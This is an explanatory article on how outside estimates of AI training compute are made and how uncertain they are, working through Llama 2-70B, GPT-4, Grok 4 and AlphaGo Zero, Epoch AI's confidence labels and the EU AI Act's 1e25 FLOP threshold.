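# How uncertain published estimates of AI training compute are

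## How training compute is estimated, and what the confidence labels mean: Llama 2-70B

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or one multiplication. Totals for large models run to 24 digits or more, so researchers write them in shorthand, such as 8.1e23 for 8.1 × 10²³. Training Llama 2-70B, a language model that Meta released in July 2023, took roughly that many FLOP.

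Developers seldom publish how much compute they used to train a model, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre. Outsiders want the figure, the study explains, because models with more training compute have tended to be more capable, the figure roughly tracks what the developer spent, and a developer can work it out before anyone uses the model. The figure also matters legally under the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, 1e23 FLOP is the usual threshold for a general-purpose model, and above 1e25 FLOP the law presumes that a model poses systemic risk, which brings extra duties for its developer.

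So most figures in circulation are outside estimates, and the main public collection of them belongs to Epoch AI, a research organisation. In November 2026 its database covered 3,731 models, with a compute figure for 1,429 of them. Analysts use these figures together to measure how fast training compute is growing. If it grows by a factor g each year, then

compute after t years = starting compute × gᵗ

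doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 ÷ ln g

Growth of 4x a year means two doublings a year, or one every 6 months. In September 2025, Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* page put growth since 2010 at 4.4x a year for notable models, meaning models with a record result, many citations, wide use or something comparable. The page gives the doubling time as "roughly every six months", and 4.4x a year works out to 5.6 months.

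### Two ways to get a figure

The first method, operation counting, needs only the size of the model and the amount of data. For most language models it comes down to

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words and word fragments of its training text. The 6 is the number of operations per parameter per token. In the forward pass, where the model predicts the next token, each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 operations. In the backward pass, the training software works out how to change each parameter to improve the prediction. For each layer, it computes how the layer's parameters affected the error and what error to pass back to the previous layer. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains that each of these two computations takes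 about as many operations as the forward pass, so the backward pass adds 4.

The formula is an approximation. Its usual source, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), leaves out the computation that depends on context length, the amount of text the model reads at once. That computation is a small part of the total when the model's width (how many numbers it uses to represent each token) is large compared with a twelfth of the context length. Erben and colleagues checked the approximation for Llama 3.1 405B, a later Meta model trained mostly on texts of moderate length. The formula gives 3.8e25 FLOP and a detailed count gives 4.06e25, a difference of about 6%.

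In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only some of the network's blocks, called "experts", so the formula uses the number of active parameters, meaning those used for a given token. If a model had 100 billion parameters but used only 20 billion on any one token, plugging in the full 100 billion would overstate its compute fivefold.

The hardware-time method starts from the machines instead:

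training compute = chips × time × peak chip speed × utilization

Peak speed is the manufacturer's figure for how many operations a chip can perform per second. No training run reaches it, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips. Utilization is the share of peak speed that a run achieves, and Epoch AI's *Estimation* page gives 30–50% as typical for large runs.

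### Llama 2-70B by both methods

Meta's researchers disclosed enough to try both. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, report 70 billion parameters, 2 trillion training tokens and 1,720,320 hours of chip time on NVIDIA A100s. In their account of the training hardware they give no utilization. For the model's entry in the database, which serves as the worked example in Epoch AI's *Records* documentation, Epoch's staff assumed 40%. They took the A100's peak as about 312 trillion operations a second, its speed for 16-bit numbers. The two calculations are then:

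1,720,320 hours × 3,600 seconds × 3.12e14 FLOP per second × 0.40 ≈ 7.7e23 FLOP

6 × 70 billion × 2 trillion = 8.4e23 FLOP

Operation counting comes out 9% higher. Epoch's recorded figure is 8.1e23, which matches the average of the two results after rounding. (The documentation prints it as "8.1e+0", evidently with the end of the exponent cut off.)

The same entry lists a utilization of 0.4191975017, which someone at Epoch, or a spreadsheet formula, seems to have calculated from the compute figure. At full speed, the chips could have done about 1.932e24 operations in the reported hours, and dividing 8.1e23 by that gives the listed utilization to all ten decimal places. The utilization is therefore almost certainly not a third piece of evidence, because putting it into the hardware formula would return 8.1e23 whatever the chips had achieved. Anyone using the database to learn what utilization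 real runs reach should exclude entries like this one.

The 9% gap between the methods probably comes from error in Epoch's guess that the A100s ran at 40% of their peak. If the parameter and token counts are right, and the factor of 6 is close enough, they must have run at about 43.5%. An earlier rule of thumb in Epoch AI's explanation of the methods was 30% for large language models. With that value, the hardware estimate would have been 5.8e23 FLOP, and operation counting would have come out 45% higher rather than 9%.

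Both calculations cover only pretraining, the first phase, in which the model learns from raw text. They exclude the later fine-tuning that turned the model into a chat assistant, so their agreement is no evidence about how much compute fine-tuning added.

For other models the gap tends to be larger, though still modest. Erben and colleagues compared the methods on 23 models from Epoch's database and found an average difference of about 1.4x, with a standard deviation of 0.68. In a smaller comparison, Epoch AI found no gap above 1.7x. However, these comparisons cover only models whose developers disclosed enough for both calculations, a small and probably unrepresentative group.

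### Which inputs can be wrong

Utilization is the weak point of the hardware-time method. In November 2026 it was on record for only 63 of the 3,731 models, even counting back-calculated values like Llama 2-70B's. For the rest, an estimator has to use a value from similar models. If the true value lies between 30% and 50%, a guess of 40% is off by a third at most. But the range may be wider. Erben and colleagues give 20–60% for language models, and if the true value is 20%, a guess of 40% doubles the estimate. Utilization is also defined in two ways. Developers sometimes have their chips repeat calculations to save memory, and one definition counts this repeated work while the other leaves it out. Using a figure that counts it inflates the estimate.

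Getting the number format wrong can cause a larger error. Chips work much faster on short, less precise numbers than on long ones, so the estimator has to use the peak speed for the format the developer used. Erben and colleagues say speed usually doubles each time the length is halved. Special circuits for 16-bit arithmetic can make the difference much larger. In Epoch AI's averages for chips in papers from 2018, peak speed was 9.4e12 FLOP per second for 32-bit numbers and 1.1e14 for 16-bit, nearly twelve times as high. When a paper doesn't state the format, Epoch infers it from the date and the developer. Before 2019 it was probably 32-bit, and for a big company's large model after that it is probably 16-bit. The format affects only the choice of peak speed, because Epoch's final total counts every operation as one, whatever its precision.

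When the chip is unknown, Epoch's staff may assume that a Google model was trained on Google's chips of that year, or use an average speed for chips of the period. Even when the chip is known, an estimator can read the wrong line of the data sheet, since NVIDIA also advertises a higher peak speed that applies only when many of the numbers in a calculation are zero. Often the chip count or training time is missing. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025), a study based on Epoch's data, found both for only 131 of 897 models, or 15%.

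Operation counting avoids all of this, but it depends on the number of tokens the model processed, which can differ from the size of the dataset. If a developer trains a model on the same trillion tokens four times, the model processes four trillion, and an estimator who misses the repeats will be too low by a factor of four. The number of passes was on record for 809 models, or 22%. Llama 2-70B's entry lists one pass, but Touvron and colleagues used their most factual sources more often than the rest, so some documents were presumably repeated several times within that pass. These repeats don't affect the estimate, because the formula uses the total number of tokens processed, which was 2 trillion. They would matter to someone who tried to reconstruct that total from a list of sources.

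In other cases the developer gives no token count, or says only "trillions", so the compute estimate is no more accurate than the guessed token count. A smaller source of error is that some papers count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation. Epoch counts them as two, as manufacturers do when they state chip speeds, so an estimator who misses the difference is off by a factor of two.

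When the information for both methods exists, Epoch AI prefers operation counting, because the hardware method usually requires an assumption about utilization. This seems right for Llama 2-70B, since the developer reported the parameters and tokens but the 40% utilization figure came from Epoch. Erben and colleagues, one of whom, Jaime Sevilla, also helped build Epoch's database, mainly recommend the hardware-time method for regulators. The two positions are compatible because a developer can measure its own utilization. Hardware records also count every operation on the developer's chips, including unusual training techniques that a simple formula would miss, and they reveal less about the model's design.

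The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept either method from a developer, as long as the developer judges the result accurate to within 30%. Llama 2-70B's two estimates would fit within that margin, but most outside estimates have a much wider one.

### The confidence labels

Epoch AI gives each record one of three labels to show how far off its compute estimate might be. It defines each label as a 90% interval, meaning that the true value should lie inside it nine times out of ten. Each interval runs from the estimate divided by a factor to the estimate multiplied by the same factor. The three factors are 3, 10 and 31, which are about half, one, and one and a half orders of magnitude (an order of magnitude is a factor of ten). The table applies all three to Llama 2-70B's figure, although the model's actual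 label is Confident.

| Label | 90% interval | Around 8.1e23 FLOP | Typical basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | divide or multiply by 3 | 2.7e23 to 2.4e24 | Reported values, or a minor assumption such as utilization |
| Likely | divide or multiply by 10 | 8.1e22 to 8.1e24 | A larger ambiguity, such as an unreported number format |
| Speculative | divide or multiply by 31 | 2.6e22 to 2.5e25 | Plausible ranges for unreported training time and hardware |

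The top of the interval is nine times the bottom for a Confident record and nearly a thousand times the bottom for a Speculative one. If Llama 2-70B's figure were labeled Speculative, the model's training compute could be below the EU's 1e23 mark or above its 1e25 threshold.

Epoch labels a record Confident if the developer reported the values directly, if Epoch could calculate them without assumptions, or if only utilization is missing, since its usual range of 0.3 to 0.5 fits well within a factor of 3. The category therefore includes both figures that developers published themselves and figures that could be off by a factor of two. For a model as well documented as Llama 2-70B, the label greatly overstates the uncertainty.

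Epoch's example of a Likely record is MedBERT, which its developers trained for one week on a single NVIDIA V100 chip. They reported neither the number format nor whether they used the chip's special circuits for fast 16-bit arithmetic, and Epoch estimates that this could change the answer by a factor of 4. At the V100's top speed of 125 trillion operations a second and 30% utilization, a week of training comes to about 2.3e19 FLOP. A quarter of that is 5.7e18. Whether this gap breaks the Confident limit depends on where the recorded figure falls in the range. A figure at either end could be wrong by 4x, but one in the middle (on a multiplicative scale) could be wrong by only 2x. The labels look more like sensible judgements about how much information is missing than the output of a calculation. Speculative records rest almost entirely on plausible ranges for unpublished facts, as with GPT-4,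 where Epoch worked from secondhand reports.

The labels are also hard to use as error bars on compute, because each one covers training compute, parameters and dataset size, and describes the most uncertain of these that is filled in. Epoch AI says that is usually compute. But a model with a published compute figure and a very uncertain dataset size could be marked Likely or Speculative, and its compute figure would be far more reliable than the label suggests. The label is therefore best read as an upper limit on the uncertainty about compute. Of the 3,535 records with an entry in the confidence field in November 2026, at least 2,106 had no compute figure, so their entries don't describe compute at all.

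The intervals are also newer than the labels. An earlier guide to the database defined the labels in words. Confident meant that all the inputs had a source and that Epoch AI, then called Epoch, had made no significant assumptions. Likely meant that it had made some assumptions but had most of the key information, and Speculative meant "multiple assumptions which could be wrong". The field was called "Epistemic status" until October 2023. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, the organisation redefined the field in terms of 90% intervals on 19 June 2024. The entry does not mention any review of labels that staff had already assigned, so some older records may carry a label based on how many assumptions went into the estimate rather than how far off it might be.

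Most people probably first see the labels in the FAQ on Epoch AI's data page, where the wording is stronger. The FAQ describes Confident records as "accurate within a factor of 3x", Likely ones within 10x and Speculative ones within 30x, but leaves out the 90% confidence level. Read literally, that is a guarantee for every record. Under the actual definition, about one Confident record in ten could be off by more than a factor of 3 without the label being wrong. It is hard to know whether the real share is near one in ten, because Epoch's documentation explains how staff choose a label but describes no test of the labels against figures that developers later disclosed.

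## GPT-4 and Grok 4: estimates for models whose makers disclose little

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 without disclosing the model's size, the amount of training text or the training hardware. Both operation counting and the hardware-time method therefore require guesswork. Epoch AI's database puts GPT-4 at 2.1e25 FLOP, about 26 times its figure for Llama 2-70B. Epoch AI says its staff used secondhand reports to estimate roughly what hardware OpenAI used and for how long.

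### GPT-4: multiplying secondhand inputs

The best-known leak appeared in the newsletter SemiAnalysis in July 2023. It described about 25,000 A100 chips running for 90 to 100 days at 32–36% of their peak speed. With the middle of each range, the hardware-time method gives

25,000 chips × 95 days × 86,400 seconds × 3.12e14 FLOP per second × 0.34 ≈ 2.2e25 FLOP

which is within 5% of Epoch's figure. The low ends together give 1.9e25 and the high ends 2.4e25. That is a narrow spread, but it leaves out the main risk, which is that the leak itself is wrong.

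Suppose instead that the chip count, the duration and the utilization could each be off by a factor of 1.5 in either direction. If all three were too high or all too low by that much, the result would be off by a factor of 1.5³, or about 3.4. But independent errors partly cancel, so if the factor of 1.5 is a 90% range for each input, the 90% range for the product is only about a factor of 2 either way. Estimators often work this out with a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws each input at random from its plausible range, multiplies the draws, and repeats this thousands of times. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) used 50,000 draws to estimate what two Chinese companies spent on training. For Hailuo 02, a video model from MiniMax, their median was $18 million, with a 90% range of $5 million to $51 million, or roughly a factor of 3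 either way.

Epoch AI's "Speculative" label for GPT-4 implies a much wider range, a factor of 31 in either direction. The low end, 6.8e23 FLOP, is below Llama 2-70B, and the high end, 6.5e26 FLOP, is above Epoch's figure for Grok 4. For three independent inputs to produce that much uncertainty, each would have to be uncertain by a factor of about 7. Utilization can't be that uncertain, because seven times 34% is more than the chips can do. The inputs may not be independent, since a single bad source could have made all of them wrong, but a factor of 31 still looks too pessimistic for GPT-4. Epoch's mid-2025 list of models above 1e25 FLOP marks the same figure "low-precision". That list uses a separate scale, on which "speculative" mostly applies to models with no number.

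An error in Epoch's GPT-4 estimate would also affect its estimates for other models. Inflection AI said it trained Inflection-2.5 with 40% of GPT-4's compute, and Epoch had to use its own GPT-4 estimate to convert that percentage into a figure of 8.4e24. In the 2025 list, Epoch raised the figure to 1.0e25 because it reasoned that Inflection-2.5 had probably used at least as much compute as its weaker predecessor.

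### Grok 4: scaling up from Grok 3

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025. At 5.0e26 FLOP, it has the highest figure in a table of notable models from Epoch AI that runs to September 2025. To estimate the resources behind it, Epoch AI started from what was known about the training of Grok 3, the previous model, and assumed how far xAI had scaled it up. The result was 246 million hours on NVIDIA H100s, the generation after the A100. Epoch describes xAI's public statements as "often vague" and warns of "significant uncertainty", but gives no numerical range. Under its labeling rules, assumptions this large would normally make a record Likely or Speculative, so the 90% interval would run at least from 5.0e25 to 5.0e27.

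The hours and the FLOP figure are hard to reconcile. Denain and Wu put the peak speed of these chips at 9.89e14 FLOP per second for 16-bit numbers. At that speed, 246 million hours would give 8.8e26 FLOP, so reaching 5.0e26 requires 57% utilization. Epoch's usual range of 30–50% would give 2.6e26 to 4.4e26, and 40% would give 3.5e26, the same as the table's figure for Grok 3. One possible explanation is that xAI did some of the training with faster 8-bit numbers. With the 8-bit peak that Denain and Wu use, 1.513e15, the required utilization drops to 37%. Epoch may also have estimated the hours and the operations from different assumptions. It is therefore unsafe to assume that one number follows from the other.

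Reinforcement learning makes the problem harder. In this phase the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards good results. xAI said it spent ten times as much computing power on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3, as Palazzolo reported in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*. But a ratio is only useful if the starting amount is known. A slide at the launch suggested that both models used the same amount of compute in pretraining. If so, and if reinforcement learning made up a share s of Grok 3's total, then

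Grok 4's compute = Grok 3's compute × (1 + 9s)

The published total is compatible with very different amounts of reinforcement learning. Starting from 3.5e26, a share of 1% gives 3.8e26, 5% gives 5.1e26 and 10% gives 6.7e26. Starting from Epoch's earlier figure for Grok 3, 4.6e26, a share of 1% is enough to reach 5.0e26.

It also matters whether "computing power" means chip time or operations. During reinforcement learning the model spends much of its time generating answers, which uses chips less efficiently than pretraining does. Denain and Wu assume a utilization of 15–35% for pretraining. For reinforcement learning they give 5–20% in the body of their article and 1–10% in the appendix. If utilization is at the geometric mean of each range, a chip performs about 44% as many operations per hour in reinforcement learning as in pretraining using the figures in the body, or 14% using those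 in the appendix.

Epoch's account of Grok 4 does not separate the two phases. Epoch generally lists fine-tuning in a separate column, and relies largely on the developer's description to decide what counts as fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning could therefore be counted in the main total for one model but not for another. It seems to be included for DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek made by training its V3 model further, mostly with reinforcement learning. Epoch's table lists 3.4e24 FLOP for V3 and 4.0e24 for R1.

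### Inferring compute from benchmark scores

When there aren't even leaks about the hardware, Epoch's staff fall back on a third method, estimating compute from the model's benchmark scores. They collect scores for models whose training compute is known, and for each benchmark they fit an S-shaped curve of score against compute. They then find the model's score on each curve and read off the corresponding compute. The estimate is the median across all available benchmarks, adjusted where possible for what is known about the developer's resources. Epoch AI used this method to estimate 1.6e25 FLOP for both Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

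To test the method, Epoch left out models with known compute and estimated their compute from the rest. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0. For Qwen-2, the method gave 3.4e24 FLOP, and the true figure was 3.0e24. For Qwen-2.5 72B, it gave 1.5e25 instead of 7.9e24, which would have wrongly put the model above the EU's 1e25 threshold. The largest error was for DeepSeek-V2, whose estimate of 4.6e24 was 4.6 times too high.

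The method assumes that every developer gets the same performance out of a given amount of compute. If a developer has better data or a more efficient design, its model will score higher than the curve predicts, and the method will overestimate the compute used. This probably happened with DeepSeek-V2, a mixture-of-experts model designed to be cheap to train. To reduce the problem, Epoch fitted its curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. That helps only when the models being estimated came out around the same time. Epoch declined to estimate Gemini 2.0 Pro's compute from its scores because the model came out later than the others, and progress in training methods would have made the estimate too high.

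Epoch doesn't use the method for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, because their scores reflect the large amount of compute they use to answer questions as well as their training. The accuracy test may also somewhat overstate how well the method works, since it covers only models with known compute. The method is meant for the most secretive developers, whose efficiency outsiders can't check.

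Compute estimates based on benchmark scores can't be used to study how those scores depend on compute. The compute figure for Claude 3 Opus comes from its scores, so the model will lie near the fitted curve however much compute Anthropic actually used. Including it would make the relationship look tighter without adding any evidence. Epoch AI advises researchers to exclude such records, which they can identify from the database's estimation method field.

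The comparison for video models is even looser. Epoch judged that OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 probably exceeded 1e25 FLOP because people preferred their output to that of Meta's Movie Gen, which Epoch put at slightly under 1e25, and because OpenAI and Google had more computing resources. Epoch's later table lists Movie Gen Video at only 1.6e24. If that entry is the right comparison, beating it is much weaker evidence that a model passed 1e25.

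### The same figures in Stanford's AI Index

Many readers will meet these numbers in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field. It uses a copy of Epoch's data from 12 February 2026, and a footnote explains all three estimation methods, including the use of benchmark scores. But its two charts of training compute plot each model as a single point, with no mention of error ranges or confidence labels in the legends or notes. The chart comparing the United States and China shows Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose compute Epoch had estimated from benchmark scores, alongside DeepSeek-V3, whose developer published the inputs for a direct calculation. Epoch AI marks models labelled Speculative with question marks in some of its own plots.

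Stanford HAI says that the US–China comparison "cannot be fully substantiated" for recent years because American developers have not reported their training compute. This makes the size of the gap between the two countries more doubtful than its direction. In Epoch's table, Grok 4 has about 33 times the training compute of Qwen3-Max, the largest Chinese model listed for 2025. Even if the Grok 4 figure were ten times too high, Grok 4 would still have about three times as much compute as Qwen3-Max.

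Training compute "can be estimated independently" while other disclosure declines, as the report says, but only up to a point. The two direct methods rely on parameter counts, dataset sizes and training duration, which the report says OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose for several of their largest models. The report gives Grok 4 a parameter count of 3 trillion, but operation counting also requires the number of training tokens and, if Grok 4 is a mixture-of-experts model, the number of active parameters.

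Uncertainty about compute carries over into estimates of environmental impact. One of the report's headline findings is that training Grok 4 emitted 72,816 tons of CO₂ equivalent. Epoch AI arrived at 154,000 tons, more than twice as much, in four steps:

1. 246 million H100-hours at up to 700 watts per chip comes to 172 GWh.
2. Servers and networking multiply this by 2.03, and cooling and power conversion by 1.2.
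3. Average power draw is about three-quarters of the maximum, which leaves about 310 GWh.
4. Natural gas generation emits 0.49 kg of CO₂ equivalent per kWh.

Stanford HAI's discussion of emissions doesn't give the chip-hours, power draw or carbon intensity behind its figure, so the source of the gap is unclear. Dropping the 2.03 multiplier for servers and networking would alone bring Epoch's result down to about 76,000 tons, but the closeness to Stanford HAI's figure may be a coincidence. Epoch's own database documentation uses different multipliers, 1.82 and, for 2025, 1.08, which together would lower its estimate by about a fifth.

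The two figures are not fully independent, since Stanford HAI says this part of the report draws on Epoch's data about individual models. If the estimate of chip-hours is wrong, Epoch's emissions figure is wrong by the same proportion. The figure of 72,816 is given to five digits, but neither calculation can be that precise.

### Are the labels calibrated?

Testing whether the labels are calibrated, so that nine intervals in ten contain the true value, would require cases in which a developer disclosed its compute after Epoch had published an estimate. Nobody appears to have published such a test. It would need a fair number of cases, because even if the labels were perfectly calibrated, 20 disclosures in a row would all fall inside their intervals about 12% of the time. The intervals would look too wide by the usual 5% standard only after 29 disclosures in a row had fallen inside them. Few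 developers of the largest models now disclose anything that could be used.

The leave-one-out results are the nearest substitute for a direct check. Epoch lists seven predictions, all within a factor of 5 of the true value, with two off by more than a factor of 3. For models like these, the range implied by a Likely label would have covered all seven errors, but the range for a Confident label would have been too narrow for two of them. These results test only one method on seven models, and they don't show how staff assign labels elsewhere.

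Revisions offer some weaker evidence. Of the models with a figure in Epoch's mid-2025 list, 22 also appear in the later table. Sixteen have the same figure to two digits, and two moved by 10% or less. The other four changed more:

| Model | Mid-2025 list | Later table | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4e25 | 2.1e26 | 3.3x higher |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.6e25 | 2.7e25 | 25% lower |
| Grok 3 | 4.6e26 | 3.5e26 | 24% lower |
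| Inflection-2.5 | 1.0e25 | 8.0e24 | 20% lower |

The change to the GPT-4.5 estimate is too large for the Confident range but within the Likely range, and the list had marked that estimate as low-precision. It had marked the Grok 3 estimate as high-precision, which is compatible with a correction of a quarter. However, a revised figure could be further from the truth than the one it replaced, and the sixteen unchanged figures may be ones that nobody had rechecked.

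### Models with no figure

The labels also can't be used to show the uncertainty about a model that has no estimate. The Epoch AI list includes o1, o3, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro as models that probably exceeded 1e25 FLOP, but gives no number for any of them. It gave 1.5e26 FLOP for Claude Opus 4, with a probable range of 5e25 to 2e26, but the later table omits both that model and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.

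GPT-5 is missing from the table too, although OpenAI released it in August 2025 and the table runs to September. Epoch AI has argued that GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but gave no figure. The table also lacks several later models that Epoch AI lists as setting records on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many benchmarks: Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025, a series of OpenAI models from GPT-5.2 Pro to GPT-5.5 Pro, and Claude Fable 5 from June 2026. Because the table's last entry is from September 2025, their absence alone doesn't prove that Epoch AI has no estimate for them. But in September 2026 Epoch AI still described Grok 4, by then more than a year old, as the largest known training run. That description covers only known runs, so a larger run at a company that discloses nothing would not have changed it.

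The missing models come mostly from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, so the recorded frontier in 2025 depends heavily on xAI, which said more about its hardware. The gap also makes forecasts hard to check. Epoch AI extrapolated past growth to project around 30 notable models above 1e26 FLOP by the start of 2027, counting only models whose compute it could estimate. The table has three: Grok 3, GPT-4.5 and Grok 4. The table stops in September 2025 and leaves out many leading models, so that count can't show whether growth in training compute has slowed.

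## AlphaGo Zero: two published figures hundreds of times apart

AlphaGo Zero is a Go-playing program that DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, described in October 2017. For years it had one of the highest compute figures of its period. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) listed it and a close relative, AlphaGo Master, as the first two models above 1e23 FLOP. Epoch AI's table now gives 6.5e20 FLOP for AlphaGo Zero and 3.4e20 for AlphaGo Master. AlphaGo Zero's figure has fallen by a factor of at least 150, and AlphaGo Master's by at least 290. Both changes exceed the factor of 31 allowed by the widest confidence label, Speculative.

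Other early estimates agree with the higher figure. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (2018) put AlphaGo Zero at 300,000 times the compute of AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. One of OpenAI's calculations for AlexNet comes to 4.7e17 FLOP, which implies about 1.4e23 FLOP for AlphaGo Zero. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) cites a finding by the researcher Alex Lyzhov that GPT-3 used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. If GPT-3 used 3.1e23 FLOP, AlphaGo Zero used about 2.1e23. These two estimates are not independent, because Lyzhov built on OpenAI's data.

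Epoch AI does not seem to have published a reason for the change, and its changelog has no entry for it. The most likely explanation is that the old and new figures count different parts of the training.

### Counting the operations

AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against itself. Before each move it ran 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue, and each simulation normally ended with the neural network evaluating one new position. A separate process trained the network to predict the results of these searches and games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues report in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that the larger of two versions trained for about 40 days. It played 29 million games, and the network learned from 3.1 million batches of 2,048 positions each.

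This version had 40 blocks, with two main layers in each. Every layer computes 256 numbers for each of the board's 361 points, using the 256 numbers from the previous layer at that point and its eight neighbours. One evaluation therefore takes about

80 layers × 2 × 361 × 256 × 256 × 9 ≈ 3.4e10 FLOP

Learning from a position takes three times as much, because of the backward pass. If a game lasts about 200 moves, the two parts of training cost

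weight updates: 3.1 million × 2,048 × 3 × 3.4e10 ≈ 6.5e20 FLOP

self-play: 29 million × 200 × 1,600 × 3.4e10 ≈ 3.2e23 FLOP

The compute used for the weight updates matches Epoch's current figure, and the compute used for self-play is in the range of the old figures. Self-play took nearly 490 times as much compute as the updates.

The 200 moves per game are an assumption. DeepMind's program usually resigned lost games early to save computation, and the rules it played under capped a game at 722 moves. The exact length hardly matters here, because even if every game had ended after one move, self-play would still have taken 1.6e21 FLOP, more than twice Epoch's current figure. The test matches alone would also exceed that figure. After every 1,000 batches, the new network played 400 games against the best one so far and replaced it only if it won more than 55% of them. Over the whole run, that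 makes 1.24 million games. At 200 moves each, they would have used about 1.3e22 FLOP, or 20 times as much compute as the weight updates.

So the current figure can't include the games. The old one almost certainly did, since Epoch AI wrote in 2024 that most of the training compute for the two AlphaGo models went on simulating games to generate data. Leaving out the games also fits the database's definition of training compute. Under that definition, staff enter a reported figure or calculate one "via GPU-hours or backpropagation gradient updates", and the gradient-update method covers only the weight updates. However, Epoch's guide had the same wording in early 2024, when the AlphaGo figures were still above 1e23, so perhaps someone at Epoch later applied the rule more strictly. Until Epoch confirms that it removed the games, this remains an inference from the arithmetic. The inference is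 weaker for AlphaGo Master because Silver and colleagues don't say how many batches that model trained on.

### What counts as training compute

A confidence label describes uncertainty about the inputs to an estimate. For example, DeepMind's smaller AlphaGo Zero, which had 20 blocks and trained for three days, learned from 700,000 batches. An estimator who mistakenly used that number for the larger version would get a result 4.4 times too low, an error that a label of Likely would cover. No label covers the difference between 6.5e20 and 3.2e23, because the two figures count different things and would still be hundreds of times apart even if each were accurate to within a few per cent.

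The definition in Epoch AI's documentation allows the same problem within the database. Chip-hours and gradient updates measure nearly the same work for a model like Llama 2-70B, but when a model generates its own training data, the chip-hours may also include the time spent generating it. Epoch's table puts AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 program for the video game StarCraft II, at 1.1e23 FLOP, about 170 times its figure for AlphaGo Zero. Some of that gap may come from the method of estimation rather than the size of the training run.

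Language models also now generate much of their own training data, because in reinforcement learning they train on their own answers. Generating a token takes about a third as much compute as training on it. If the model trains once on every token it generates, counting generation therefore adds a third to the compute for this phase. If it trains on only one token in ten, counting generation multiplies the compute by 4.3. Both effects are far smaller than AlphaGo Zero's, mainly because a language model normally runs once per token, whereas AlphaGo Zero's network ran about 1,600 times per move.

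The effect on a model's total also depends on how much reinforcement learning it had. According to *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, a 2025 piece by Epoch AI and researchers at Google DeepMind, reinforcement learning took about a fifth as much compute as pretraining for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model. At that share, the choice of what to count would usually change the total by much less than a factor of 3. But the piece also estimates that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, so the choice probably matters more for later models.

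Epoch AI's totals include pretraining and post-training (all training after the first phase) but leave out the compute used to generate synthetic data, which is text that one model writes for another to learn from. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating this data took about 25% as much compute as pretraining, a share Epoch considers unusually high. A March 2026 copy of Epoch's data on DataHub has a separate column for compute used to generate synthetic or distillation data, so Epoch may be tracking this compute without including it in the total.

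Distillation, which trains a small "student" model to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher", can make a much larger difference. Training DistilBERT, an early example, took 3% as much compute as training its teacher, BERT, so including the teacher's training raises DistilBERT's figure about 34-fold. It is reasonable to include it, because the student couldn't have learned what it did without the teacher. It is also reasonable to leave it out, because a developer may use one teacher for many students, and adding the teacher's compute to each would count the same operations repeatedly.

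All these figures also leave out experiments and failed runs. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022) explains that the database covers only the final training run because researchers generally don't report the rest. At the three companies Epoch AI examined, final runs accounted for less than half of research and development spending on compute.

### The EU's 1e25 threshold

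The EU's AI Act defines training compute more broadly than Epoch does. Its preamble says the term covers activities meant to improve a model's capabilities before release, such as pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Under that definition, AlphaGo Zero's self-play would almost certainly count.

A model can therefore exceed the legal threshold of 1e25 FLOP even if Epoch's database lists it below that. If Epoch's figure for a model were 8.5e24 FLOP, and the developer had used another 25% on synthetic data, the legal total would be about 1.06e25. The model would then fall under the presumption of systemic risk, even though Epoch's figure was correct by Epoch's definition.

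Ordinary uncertainty alone is often large enough to leave the question open. Epoch's figure for Inflection-2, a language model Inflection AI announced in November 2023, is 1.0e25. A label of Confident would put the true value between 3.3e24 and 3.0e25, so the estimate gives almost no indication of which side of the line the model is on. Even the 30% margin the European Commission allows developers wouldn't settle it, since it gives a range of 7.0e24 to 1.3e25.

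An estimate that could be off by a factor of 3 in either direction places a model clearly on one side of the 1e25 line only if it is below 3.3e24 or above 3.0e25. Epoch's figures for GPT-4 (2.1e25) and Claude 3 Opus (1.6e25) are both between those values, and the real uncertainty about these models is probably wider than a factor of 3. With a 30% margin, the doubtful range shrinks to between 7.7e24 and 1.4e25. Outside estimates can help a regulator decide which developers to ask, but for a model near the line, the regulator needs the developer's own records.

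### What the two AlphaGo models did to measured trends

OpenAI's 2018 analysis found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown more than elevenfold a year. The analysis used about 15 models, and AlphaGo Zero came near the end of the period, where a single point has the most influence on the slope of a fitted line.

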